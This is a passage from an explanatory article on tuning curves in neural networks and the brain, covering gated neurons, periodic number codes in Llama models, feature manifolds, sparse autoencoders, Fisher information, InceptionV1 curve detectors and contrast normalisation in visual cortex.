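| s | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s − 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
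| −2 ReLU(s − 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| ReLU(s − 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The double-strength ramp turns the rise into a fall at s = 2, and the last ramp stops the fall at s = 3. If the unit that adds them up is a ReLU unit, it outputs zero whenever the sum is negative, so the first two ramps are enough.

Many current language models, including the Llama models made by Meta, use *gated* neurons instead of plain ReLU units. A gated neuron computes two pre-activations, g and u, and multiplies them after passing g through a smooth relative of the ReLU:

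f = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. When g is large and u is far below zero, the neuron subtracts its output from the model's running state. Suppose g stays at 5 while u = s − 10. The activation is then about −50 at s = 0, zero at s = 10 and about 50 at s = 20. This curve encodes which side of 10 the stimulus is on and how far it is from 10, whereas a ReLU would have set the lower half to zero. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) criticises the habit of defining what a neuron represents by the inputs that give it high positive pre-activations. The habit comes from ReLU networks, where negative pre-activations have no effect. In models that use SiLU, they do affect later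 layers, since SiLU(−1) is about −0.27.

Gating also removes the restriction on peaks. If g = s and u = 4 − s, the activation for s = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 0, 2.2, 3.5, 2.9 and 0, so one neuron produces a bump from one linear coordinate. Unlike an ordinary bell curve, this one falls below zero, reaching −5 at s = 5.

Bell-shaped and band-shaped responses are common in language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) plotted the activations of single neurons in Llama3-8B for many pairs of numbers. One neuron is highly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other number neurons are monotonic, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports both kinds, in proportions that differ between model families.

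### Waves

A periodic tuning curve repeats at a fixed interval T:

f(s) = A cos(2π(s − s₀) / T)

A periodic curve with period T encodes the position of s within a cycle, which is the remainder when s is divided by T. Two such waves a quarter of a cycle apart, a cosine and a sine, determine this remainder completely because together they give an angle on a circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found periodic tuning curves in Llama-3.1-8B when they asked it questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model's middle layers add 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, that take part in the addition, and averaged each neuron's activation over all prompts with the same sum. The averages swing between positive and negative as the sum grows, and the neurons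 fall into clusters with different periods. Linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict a quantity, reliably recovered waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

All six of these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same value on every wave. This fits another result from the same experiments, in which transplanting activations from the August question into an addition prompt raised the probabilities of both 14 and 114 as answers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need the hundreds place here because sums of months are always small.

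To test whether the model uses the waves, the researchers set them to the values for a different sum. The answer tended to move to the corresponding month, although the probes had been fitted only on plain additions. The researchers had to amplify the waves tenfold, which suggests that later computation doesn't depend on these features alone. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that a neuron whose activation has a certain period in the sum often raises the scores of answers with the same period.

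Building a long wave from ramps would take about two units per cycle, but a language model doesn't have to build it that way. It receives 14 as a token with its own learned vector, not as an amount, and training can arrange the vectors of number tokens in any pattern, including a circle. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number vectors of Transformers (the design behind most current language models), language models of other designs and older word-embedding methods. Only some of these systems cleanly encoded remainders. Removing certain signals from the training data, such as the co-occurrence of numbers with text, made the remainders harder to read out, but the waves persisted. A wave in the vectors is therefore weak evidence that the network has a usable remainder.

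### Quantities along a curved path

A layer can represent a quantity by its position along a path through activation space. If the path is straight, every ReLU unit that reads it has monotonic tuning. A bend changes this. Suppose the quantity is an angle θ and the path is a circle, so that the layer's activations are (cos θ, sin θ). A unit in the next layer with weights (cos φ, sin φ) and a constant of −b then has the activation

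f(θ) = ReLU(cos(θ − φ) − b)

The curve is a bump that peaks at θ = φ. It reaches zero 60° to either side of the peak when b = 0.5, and 26° to either side when b = 0.9. Units that differ only in φ have bumps of the same shape centered at different points around the circle, without any need to combine ramps.

Researchers call such a path a *feature manifold*. Gurnee and colleagues mapped one by wrapping prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaging Haiku's activations for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. In a dictionary from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, ten features have smooth, bell-like tuning to the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and features for larger counts cover wider ranges. Two features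 are active across most counts, and the ten together reproduce the curve with only slight kinks.

A linear probe also predicts the count from the model's activations, with an R² of 0.985 (a perfect prediction would score 1). This good linear fit doesn't rule out a curve, because a path can advance steadily in one direction while it twists in others. The curve also matters to the model's behavior. Within the six dimensions, the researchers replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, and this changed whether the model ended the line.

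Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the curve bends because a straight line would have to be too long. If 150 counts were each a distance δ from the next, the line would be about 150δ long. The highest counts would then have very large activations, and Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which removes differences in length. On a bent path, all points can stay at a similar distance from the origin while neighbouring counts remain separate.

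Fitting a strongly curved path into few dimensions can add a faint second bump to a tuning curve, so such a bump need not mark a second preferred value. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to detect individual counts and found that each probe's response falls on both sides of its peak, then rises slightly again further out. They call this *ringing* and reproduced it by projecting points on a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, from 150 dimensions to five.

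### How a sparse autoencoder divides the path

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent such a path. In *capture*, a small fixed group of features is active everywhere on the path, and the mixture of their activations gives the position. In *shattering*, each feature is active on its own stretch of the path. In *dilution*, many redundant features overlap. They made artificial data from known circles, spheres, helices and other forms, and varied how many features the autoencoder could use at once. Capture was best when the autoencoder could use about four features. With fewer, it shattered the forms, and with many more it diluted them.

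They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts such as years, temperatures and colours, the reconstruction kept improving as they added features, even after the features far outnumbered the dimensions the path occupies, which indicates dilution. The tuning curves for years are smooth, local and overlapping. Most of the autoencoders also have features for the last digit of the year, which activate once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade.

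The width of a feature's bell therefore depends partly on the dictionary. Two autoencoders trained on the same model may divide a path differently, one into a few wide stretches and the other into many narrow ones. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains why separate training runs find different features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes a further possible problem, that an autoencoder may reduce its error by using more and more features to cover one path instead of learning rarer features. Gurnee and colleagues found Haiku's character-count features in dictionaries of several sizes, but some had split according to line width.

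T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the line-breaking study on openly available models and again found hill-shaped curves, but labels generated automatically from single features often missed those features' role in counting. A researcher who wants to see the model's own representation can average its activations at each value of the quantity, as Gurnee and colleagues did, and plot the path the averages trace.

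### Where a neuron discriminates best

A neuron responds most at the peak of its tuning curve, but that is usually not where it best separates two similar stimuli. Suppose its responses r vary normally around f(s) with a standard deviation of σ. A small change δ in the stimulus shifts the average response by about f′(s)δ, where f′ is the slope of the curve. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the shift is d′ = |f′(s)|δ / σ. Squaring this and dividing by δ² gives the Fisher information:

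I(s) = f′(s)² / σ²

The general definition of Fisher information, I(s), gives the same result. It is the average squared rate at which the logarithm of a response's probability changes with s. For normal noise, that rate is (r − f(s)) f′(s) / σ². Since (r − f(s))² averages σ², the average squared rate is f′(s)² / σ². Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that the smallest difference in s an observer can detect is at best proportional to 1/√I(s).

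Now take the bell curve f(s) = rmax × exp[−½ ((s − smax) / w)²], with w for the width because σ here stands for the noise. Its slope is −f(s)(s − smax) / w², so

I(s) = rmax² (s − smax)² / (w⁴σ²) × exp[−((s − smax) / w)²]

At the peak, s − smax is zero, so the information is also zero. The information is greatest exactly w from the peak on either side, which follows from setting the derivative of I(s) to zero.

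The cat cell from the first section has rmax = 52 spikes per second and w = 14.7°. Suppose its noise has a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second. On the flank, 14.7° from the preferred angle, the slope is 2.1 spikes per second per degree, so a tilt of 2.3° changes the average response by one standard deviation. At the peak, the same tilt lowers the average response by only about 0.65 spikes per second, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation.

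The noise in spike counts usually grows with the firing rate. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, the information is f′(s)² / f(s). The most informative points then move outwards to 1.41w from the peak, or 21° for the cat cell, but the information at the peak is still zero. If the neurons in a population have independent noise, their information adds up, so the flank of one neuron's curve can provide information about stimuli at another neuron's peak.

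For the other shapes, the table assumes constant noise.

| Shape | Formula | Where I(s) is largest | Stimuli with the same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | ReLU(s − s₀) | Equal everywhere above s₀ | All values below s₀ |
| Saturating | 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − s₀))) | At s₀ | Almost the same for all values far to one side |
| Step | 0 below s₀, 1 above | Only at the jump | All values on the same side |
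| Bell | exp[−½ ((s − smax) / w)²] | At a distance w from the peak | The mirror image across the peak |
| Two-sided | w(s − s₀) | Equal everywhere | None |
| Wave | cos(2πs / T) | A quarter of a cycle from each peak | Mirror images and all repeats |

Fisher information describes only small differences between stimuli. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, instead calculated how far a neuron's responses to a given stimulus narrow down, on average, which stimulus it was. For a typical bell-shaped curve with little noise, the best-encoded stimuli were 37° to either side of the peak, close to the steepest points. With four times as much noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak, because many stimuli can produce a middling response but only those near the peak are likely to produce a very high one. A visual cortex cell with an average firing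 rate was in this noisy regime. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* reports that the peak also has the advantage in small populations. The flanks are therefore best for distinguishing similar stimuli, but the peak can be best for distinguishing the preferred stimulus from all others.

### Applying this to a network without noise

In a trained network σ is normally zero, so the formula gives infinite information wherever the curve has any slope. To use it, a researcher must add noise or assume some. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, assume weakly noisy activations, and note that dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, adds a kind of noise. From this assumption they derive that a network that has learned to categorize inputs should be most sensitive near the category boundaries, though generally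 not exactly on them. In an earlier numerical test, *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023) added Poisson-like noise to a network with 32 hidden units and found that, after training, Fisher information was greatest at the category boundary.

Where a bell curve discriminates best depends on the assumed noise: at a distance of w from its peak under constant noise, and 1.41w under Poisson noise. Measurements on the noiseless network can't show which assumption is right, though outside evidence sometimes helps. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) used Fisher information in six layers of VGG16, an image classifier, to predict which changes to an image people would notice most and least. Predictions from the early layers matched human judgements better than those from the later ones.

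A researcher could instead treat the real variation between prompts as the noise. But a longer prompt or an unusual word may shift many units together, which would make the noise correlated. Adding up the units' information as if they were independent would then give the wrong total.

### Monotonic or bell-shaped?

The 2015 LSTM tracked the length of a line with one falling ramp, while Haiku uses ten bells for nearly the same quantity. Without noise, one ramp could encode any amount, but with noise it is less precise than a bell because its slope is shallower. A ramp that rises to a maximum R over 150 characters has a slope of R/150. A bell with the same maximum and a width of w = 10 has a slope of about R/16 at its steepest points, so with equal noise it can resolve differences about one-ninth as large. The bell is this precise only on its two flanks, so a code made of bells needs enough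 units to cover the range.

Monotonic units can achieve the same precision by dividing the range between them. Ten saturating units that each rise over a different stretch of 15 characters have slopes of R/15 and together cover all 150. But in the middle of the range, about half of the saturating units are at their maximum, whereas only the two or three nearest bells respond. Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few features active, which favors bells even where the model itself uses another code.

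How easily a later layer can read the code depends on what it has to compute. It can recover the amount from a ramp with one weight, and detect "more than 20" with a threshold. But a weighted sum of ramps that all span the whole range is only another ramp, so it can't single out values near 20. A weighted sum of bells can follow almost any smooth function, because each weight sets the output near one peak.

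Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Two, four or eight simulated sensory neurons had to drive a larger number of downstream neurons through weighted sums, and a program searched for the tuning curves with the smallest error. The best curves were monotonic when the downstream responses only rose or only fell, and non-monotonic when they oscillated. When the target responses had both a trend and a local peak, the best set mixed the two kinds of curve. Changing how often each stimulus occurred never produced monotonic curves by itself. Salinas suggests that neurons respond differently to contrast and to orientation because high contrast is more likely than low contrast to call for action, while no orientation is more likely to do so than another.

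The main disadvantage of a bell-shaped curve is that two different stimuli can produce the same response. Some of Haiku's *attention heads*, components that move information from one token to another, respond to the number of characters left in the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that one such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters, although many words would need a line break before them at 5 and few would at 17. Two other heads in the same layer peak at different distances, and the sum of the three heads' outputs distinguishes all the values. A ramp responds differently to each value above its threshold, but it is ambiguous when two numbers are present at once. Bells for 3 and 30 can both be active, whereas a single ramp has only one value, which a different number could produce on its own.

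## What do the curve detectors of an image network show?

A curve detector is a unit that responds to arcs at a particular orientation. In 2020, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and four colleagues published a long paper on ten such units in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The paper became the standard example of tuning measurement in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally.

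Researchers disagreed at the time about whether single neurons in these networks represent properties that people can describe in words, though most accepted that units in the first layer detect edges. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw. Their detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, which makes the wiring easier to trace. Finding curve detectors was also unsurprising. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article in the same series, notes that biologists had already discovered them in the visual cortex of animals.

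Turning an upward-opening arc by 180° makes it open downwards, whereas a bar looks the same after half a turn. The orientation of a curve therefore covers the full 360°.

Cammarata and colleagues make four claims about the ten units. *Causality* means that curves themselves activate the units, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves. *Generality* means that each unit responds to curves of many radii and largely ignores their brightness, colour and texture. *Purity* means that a unit has no important second function. Many neurons in image networks are instead *polysemantic*, which means that they respond to unrelated things. *Family* means that the units together cover every orientation.

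### Photographs at every level of activation

Much of the work concerns unit 379 in layer 3b (3b:379). Its pre-activation averages about −200 on the training images and is above zero in about 11% of cases. Among those cases, frequency falls exponentially as activation increases.

The researchers sampled photographs at random from the unit's whole range of activations, not just the top, to see what each level corresponds to. The strongest activations came from curves at the unit's preferred orientation. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Pre-activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45° away from the preferred orientation. The most negative values came from curves more than 45° away. A curve at the wrong orientation therefore suppresses the unit more than no curve does,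 which is visible only in the pre-activations.

Two further methods suggest that 3b:379 detects curves rather than clocks, although many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks. *Feature visualisation* adjusts the pixels of an artificial image to maximise the unit's activation. The result was always a curve, even when the researchers added a reward for varied images. *Attribution* measures how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to the response to a particular photograph. The pre-activation of 3b:379 is a weighted sum of those units' activations, so each unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its weight. The researchers turned these contributions back into pictures, which showed curves.

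Without seeing their activations, Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups: curves near the preferred orientation, curves more than 45° away from it, imperfect curves, and images with no curve. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. The four groups separated cleanly by activation.

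Some images that he had labelled as having no curve activated the unit. Attribution pictures for many of them showed faint curves that he had missed, and the researchers suggest that 3b:379 is here "a superhuman curve detector". This evidence is partly circular, because the attribution pictures are built from the features of the previous layer that excite the unit. Many of those features detect lines and early curves, so the pictures are likely to look curved whatever the photograph contains. The labels also come from one person, who was testing his own hypothesis. He couldn't fit the labels to the activations, which were hidden from him, but someone else might have disagreed about which images showed an imperfect curve and which showed none.

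### Frequency or expected value

The sample of 800 images over-represents strong activations. To describe the unit's ordinary behavior, the researchers had to multiply each label's share of an activation band by how often that band occurs. Strong responses are too rare to see on the resulting graph of frequencies. Unit 3b:379 is off most of the time, and when it is on, its activation is usually weak and the image often has no obvious curve.

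They therefore weighted each activation by its size. The average, or expected, activation is

E[a] = Σ a × p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of activation a. Each term in the sum is that level's contribution. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the unit's expected activation.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 10% of images, none of which contains a curve, 400 on the 0.3% that contain a clear curve, and 0 on the rest. Images with curves then make up only 3% of the images that activate the unit. But they contribute 0.003 × 400 = 1.2 to its expected activation, while the other images contribute 0.10 × 10 = 1.0, so curves account for 55% of the total.

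Weighting activations by size is reasonable for measuring what the unit passes on. The next layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the result to others, so an activation of 400 shifts the sum forty times as much as an activation of 10. The researchers point out that strong responses matter even more than the expected value implies in networks that use max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a neighbourhood.

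The measure is weak evidence of how reliably the unit detects curves. Cammarata's labels imply that most curves are in images that activate 3b:379 weakly or not at all, because those images are so much more numerous. Cammarata and colleagues didn't publish a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of false alarms and misses, because labelling errors would dominate it. In the invented example, if the labeller mistakenly sees a curve in 1% of the 89.7% of images that leave the unit off, those errors make up 0.9% of all images, three times as many as the real curves. The unit would then appear to miss three-quarters of all curves even if it missed none. Such errors are a good reason to distrust a low recall figure, but the true figure is still unknown. Gale and colleagues' recommendation to count hits and false alarms would be hard to follow here without much better labels.

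The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. The 55% and the attribution pictures together make a frequent second function unlikely, but the remainder could still include a rare one, so the unit may not be entirely pure.

### Rotating photographs

To test the claim that the curve units form a family, the researchers rotated photographs and plotted the units' activations together, calling the result a joint tuning curve. Each unit's activation forms a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's activation falls, another's rises.

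Responses to the photographs in the previous experiment reach zero about 45° from a unit's preferred orientation, which suggests that each bump is roughly 90° wide. Ten evenly spaced units would be 36° apart, so two or three of them would respond to any given curve. The real units are not evenly spaced.

Rotation is one of the few changes an experimenter can make to a photograph without redrawing it. It is hard, for example, to double the radius of a curve in a photograph without changing anything else. To vary the radius, the researchers drew their own stimuli, following similar experiments on biological neurons.

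### Drawn curves

The drawings varied in orientation and curvature, and a heatmap showed a unit's activation for every combination of the two. The most effective simple arcs raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and they had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in the unit's feature visualisation. Changing an arc's colour or filling in its shape made little difference, which supports the generality claim.

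On the heatmap, the region of strong activation is a triangle because a unit responds to a wider range of orientations when the arc is more tightly curved. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L / r radians, so a tighter arc of the same length contains more directions and is more likely to include the unit's preferred one. If L is 30 pixels, the arc turns through 29° at a radius of 60 pixels and 115° at a radius of 15. A full circle contains every direction. At the other extreme, an edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and the units respond partially to edges within a narrow band of orientations.

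The triangle has ragged edges. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature can shift the activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues describe the curve detectors as fragile. The same problem appears in other families of units, as early as the edge detectors of the second layer. The researchers varied only two properties and suspect that a search through all possible pixel changes would find worse cases. The generality claim therefore holds for large changes in colour or radius but not for every small change. A tuning curve drawn through a few widely spaced orientations can also look much smoother than the unit's actual response.

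### From an angle to an arc

Since the units respond partly to straight edges, they might respond to any shape with an edge in the right direction. The researchers tested this with angles, pairs of straight lines that meet at a corner. The heatmap for angles has two streaks, one for each side of the angle. Each streak appears where that side lies along a tangent of the preferred curve. The response is strongest where the streaks meet, at the angle that most resembles the preferred arc.

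They then rounded the corner in steps until the angle became an arc. With each step, the peak response rose and the space between the streaks filled in, until the heatmap showed the same triangle as for curves. The peak response only rises with the amount of rounding, while the same unit's tuning for orientation is bell-shaped. An angle is therefore a weak version of the preferred stimulus, so the unit's response to it is not evidence of a second function.

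The units also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and this preference is harder to explain. Such *combing* occurs in many image networks, including ones trained on pictures of places. The researchers consider several explanations, including that many real curves have such lines, as on clock faces and spoked wheels. Combing might also be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors. The researchers cite weak evidence of combing in the brain from another team, which found that a circular shape with lines protruding outwards was among the images that most strongly excited a neuron in the macaque's area V4.

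### Radial tuning curves and echoes

A heatmap for every unit takes up a lot of space. A *radial tuning curve* wraps the orientation axis around a circle and shows activation as distance from the centre. A unit with one preferred orientation appears as a single petal, and the petals of a complete family fill the circle. Cammarata suggested this plot, which made it possible to compare curve units in four consecutive layers.

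| Layer | Units that respond to curves | Radial tuning curve |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | Small sets of concentric curves; edges with a comb of perpendicular lines | A main petal and a weak one on the opposite side |
| 3a | Curve detectors resembling those in 3b | A main petal and a weak one on the opposite side |
| 3b | The ten curve detectors | One petal |
| 4a | Curved parts of objects, spirals and other complex shapes | Often several petals |

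The researchers call the weak response 180° from the preferred orientation an *echo*. A unit with an echo activates slightly for an arc that bends the opposite way. The echoes are gone by layer 3b.

A radial tuning curve can be misleading on its own. The photographs that activate unit 4a:406 show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and Cammarata and colleagues conclude that it detects a tilted circle in three dimensions. The tuning curve was measured with drawings of flat arcs, which did not vary that tilt, so the unit looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with unexplained responses at two other angles.

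The plot for 3b also shows a weakness in the family claim, because there are two large gaps between the petals at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers attribute this partly to *double curve* detectors, other units in the layer that respond to curves at two very different orientations. The layer can therefore cover orientations that the ten units cover poorly, but only by using units that do not fit the purity claim.

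### Building the detectors by hand

Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes reverse engineering a network as first understanding its neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The tuning study belongs to the first step, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) took the second step for the same neurons in *Curve Circuits*.

The network assembles curves gradually. Early filters respond to short edges. Later units combine these into longer lines and rough curves, and units in layer 3b combine those into cleaner curves. A curve detector has positive weights for lines tangent to its curve at each point. The wiring is nearly the same for every orientation, apart from being rotated, so an explanation of one detector largely covers the others.

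Olah then built a network using these principles, setting the weights by hand instead of training them, and Cammarata extended it. It has about 50,000 parameters. The researchers showed it the same kind of drawn curves they had used on InceptionV1, and the responses of its hand-built units approximated those of InceptionV1's curve detectors across a range of radii and orientations.

The hand-built network's design came from studying InceptionV1's trained weights, and the tuning curves served as a check. The match is therefore stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than if the builders had adjusted their weights until the curves agreed, since many circuits can produce the same curve. It shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to produce the measured tuning for orientation and radius. The hand-built network doesn't reproduce the natural units' tolerance of different colours and textures,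 so this explanation doesn't cover the part of InceptionV1 that supplies it.

### Filling the gaps

Four years later, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) reached a different view of the gaps in the family by training sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. For layer 3b, she used only the branch where earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated, and gave the dictionary eight times as many entries as that branch has units. She tested the resulting features with drawn curves of the same kind and plotted their responses as radial tuning curves.

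Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to orientations that no single unit was tuned to. The network had already represented these curves as patterns across several units.

The autoencoder split one double curve detector mainly into three features: a detector for each of the two curves and a feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had produced the last feature in error, so she trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on active features. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This supports her suspicion, although a heavier penalty also changes which features an autoencoder learns. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic count.

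Gorton also warns that a widely available copy of InceptionV1, converted from one software library to another, behaved significantly differently from the original because one normalisation step was slightly different. She corrected the copy before measuring anything.

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, studied orientation without choosing curve units in advance. She made 32 versions of each image by rotating it to 16 angles and adding mirror images, then trained a dictionary to predict the activations for all 32 from those for the original. Each dictionary entry has 32 parts, one for each version, and comparing them shows which rotations leave a feature unchanged. The curve features in 3b matched themselves only after a full turn, whereas a straight-line feature also matched after half a turn. This agrees with the absence of echoes in the radial tuning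 curves of 3b.

Curve detectors also occur in vision transformers, a very different kind of network that cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) plots radial tuning curves for curve features that sparse autoencoders found in the second layer of such a network. Each feature responded to its own range of angles, and together they covered the circle.

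### Many detectors or one curve?

If a finer dictionary keeps finding curve detectors between the existing ones, the number of detectors may depend more on the dictionary than on the network. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested this idea in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). Each entry in their dictionary is a block of directions that switch on and off together, rather than a single direction. The overall size of the block's activation shows how strongly a concept is present, and the mixture of directions shows which version of it.

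When each block had 16 directions, a single block was active for curves at every orientation. On a radial plot, the ten units and Gorton's features appear as many petals, while the block covers the whole circle. As the drawn curve rotates, the block's output moves along a closed path. Fel and colleagues conclude that the units and the features are partial views of this one path, and that having many sparse autoencoder features is an artefact of the method. This is an example of the shattering that Bhalla and colleagues described.

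The researchers then split the path into waves, or Fourier modes, that repeat a whole number of times per turn. Any closed path is a sum of such waves, so finding them alone proves nothing. For comparison, they fed the same block an artificial input that contained only the slowest wave plus random noise, with as much energy outside that wave as the real input has.

| Repeats every | Share of variance, real curves | Share of variance, slowest wave plus noise |
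|---|---|---|
| 360° | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| 180° | 18.3% | 0.04% |
| 120° | 12.0% | 0.04% |
| 90° | 7.2% | 0.04% |

The faster waves are hundreds of times stronger than noise would make them, so they come from the network. They also help to explain the shape of the tuning curves. A unit that read only the slowest wave would have the response cos θ, with θ measured from its preferred orientation, and would fall to half of its peak at 60°. Suppose it reads the first three waves in proportion to their amplitudes, which are the square roots of their variances:

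f(θ) = cos θ + 0.55 cos 2θ + 0.45 cos 3θ

This falls to half at 33° and reaches zero at about 54°, closer to the roughly 45° that the photographs suggested for 3b:379. At 180° it is −0.9, which a ReLU sets to zero, so there is no echo. A unit that gives the 180° wave more weight does have an echo. For example, cos θ + 1.5 cos 2θ is 2.5 at the preferred orientation, −1.5 at 90° and 0.5 at 180°, so the echo is one-fifth as high as the main peak. Olah and others reported families of curve units whose tuning repeats every 180° in 2020, and Fel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for them.

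Their method favours this kind of result because it assumes that a concept occupies a small region with several dimensions. On artificial data built on that assumption, single blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each known shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but real activations may not have that structure. The ten units are harder to dismiss as an artefact than the autoencoder features are, because InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each unit separately and passes those separate outputs to the next layer. The units' tuning curves accurately describe what the units do, even if the network can distinguish more or fewer than ten curve orientations.

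## How do network units respond to contrast?

Contrast is a measure of stimulus strength, unlike the orientation of a curve. Most cells in the visual cortex respond more strongly as contrast rises, until their responses level off. The response of a unit in an image network may level off too, but some network designs prevent this and others guarantee it, whatever the network learns.

### Contrast in the visual cortex

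Dean (1981), in *The relationship between response amplitude and contrast for cat striate cortical neurones*, recorded from 43 neurons in the cat's striate cortex (V1, the first cortical area to process visual signals) while showing the animals moving striped gratings. A cell's firing rate did not change until the contrast passed a threshold. Above it, the response typically rose linearly with contrast up to about 30%, then flattened to varying degrees. Tolhurst, Movshon and Thompson (1981) found the same pattern, and also found that a cell's stronger responses varied more from trial to trial.

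In *Striate cortex of monkey and cat*, Albrecht and Hamilton (1982) measured the contrast response in both animals. Later papers, such as *Attentional modulation of firing rate and synchrony in a model cortical network*, cite them for the saturating formula introduced in the first section as the Naka-Rushton equation. The formula has no true threshold, but it can appear to have one. At 2% contrast, the first section's example cell (Rmax = 100, n = 2, C50 = 20%) fires 1 spike per second, which is hard to tell from spontaneous firing.

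Many cells don't follow the formula over the full range of contrasts. *Contrast Adaptation Contributes to Contrast-Invariance of Orientation Tuning of Primate V1 Cells* reports contrast curves for 81 cells in the marmoset, a small monkey. In 34 of them, the response had not levelled off by 100% contrast. Another 13 showed *supersaturation*, meaning that the response peaked at an intermediate contrast and then declined. To give every cell a C50, the researchers left out the declining part of the supersaturating curves. For the cells that had not levelled off, they used the response at 100% contrast as the maximum, which is the correction described in the first section. Under that rule, a cell whose response is proportional to contrast gets a C50 of 50%, even though it doesn't saturate.

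Lowering the contrast reduces the height of a cell's orientation curve but leaves its preferred angle and width largely unchanged. Preferences for more complex features behave similarly. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* compared natural-looking textures with noise that had the same mix of fine and coarse detail. In areas V2 and V4, which receive signals by way of V1, faint textures evoked weaker and later responses than strong ones, but still evoked more activity than equally faint noise.

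### Divisive normalisation

Heeger proposed an explanation for both facts in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex* (1992). Earlier models had treated the simplest V1 cells as a weighted sum of the light on the receptive field, with negative totals set to zero, which is what a ReLU unit without a constant computes. As Carandini points out, scaling the contrast of a stimulus would scale the response of a linear cell by the same factor, whereas real cells saturate. In Heeger's model the cells also inhibit one another, which in effect divides each cell's response by the activity of many others:

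R = γ Dⁿ / (aⁿ + Nⁿ)

D is the cell's drive, the weighted sum before any division. N is the pooled drive of many cells with different preferences, a is a constant that prevents division by zero, and γ sets the overall scale. Doubling the contrast c of a grating doubles both the drive and the pool, so D = dc and N = pc. The number d depends on how well the grating suits this cell, while p hardly depends on the grating's angle, because the pool includes cells that prefer every angle. Substituting these and dividing top and bottom by pⁿ gives

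R = γ (d/p)ⁿ × cⁿ / ((a/p)ⁿ + cⁿ)

This is the Naka-Rushton equation with Rmax = γ(d/p)ⁿ and C50 = a/p. At low contrast the constant dominates the denominator and the response grows as cⁿ. At high contrast the constant is negligible and c cancels out, so the response levels off at Rmax.

The grating's angle affects d, which appears in Rmax but not in C50, so changing the angle multiplies the whole contrast curve by a fixed factor. A ceiling inside each cell, such as a limit on its firing rate, would not scale the curve this way. The table is for γ = 100, n = 2, a = 20% and p = 1, and a tilted grating that drives the cell half as strongly as one at the preferred angle.

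| Contrast | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred angle | 20 | 50 | 80 | 94 |
| Tilted, pooled divisor | 5 | 12.5 | 20 | 23.5 |
| Tilted, ceiling inside the cell | 6 | 20 | 50 | 80 |

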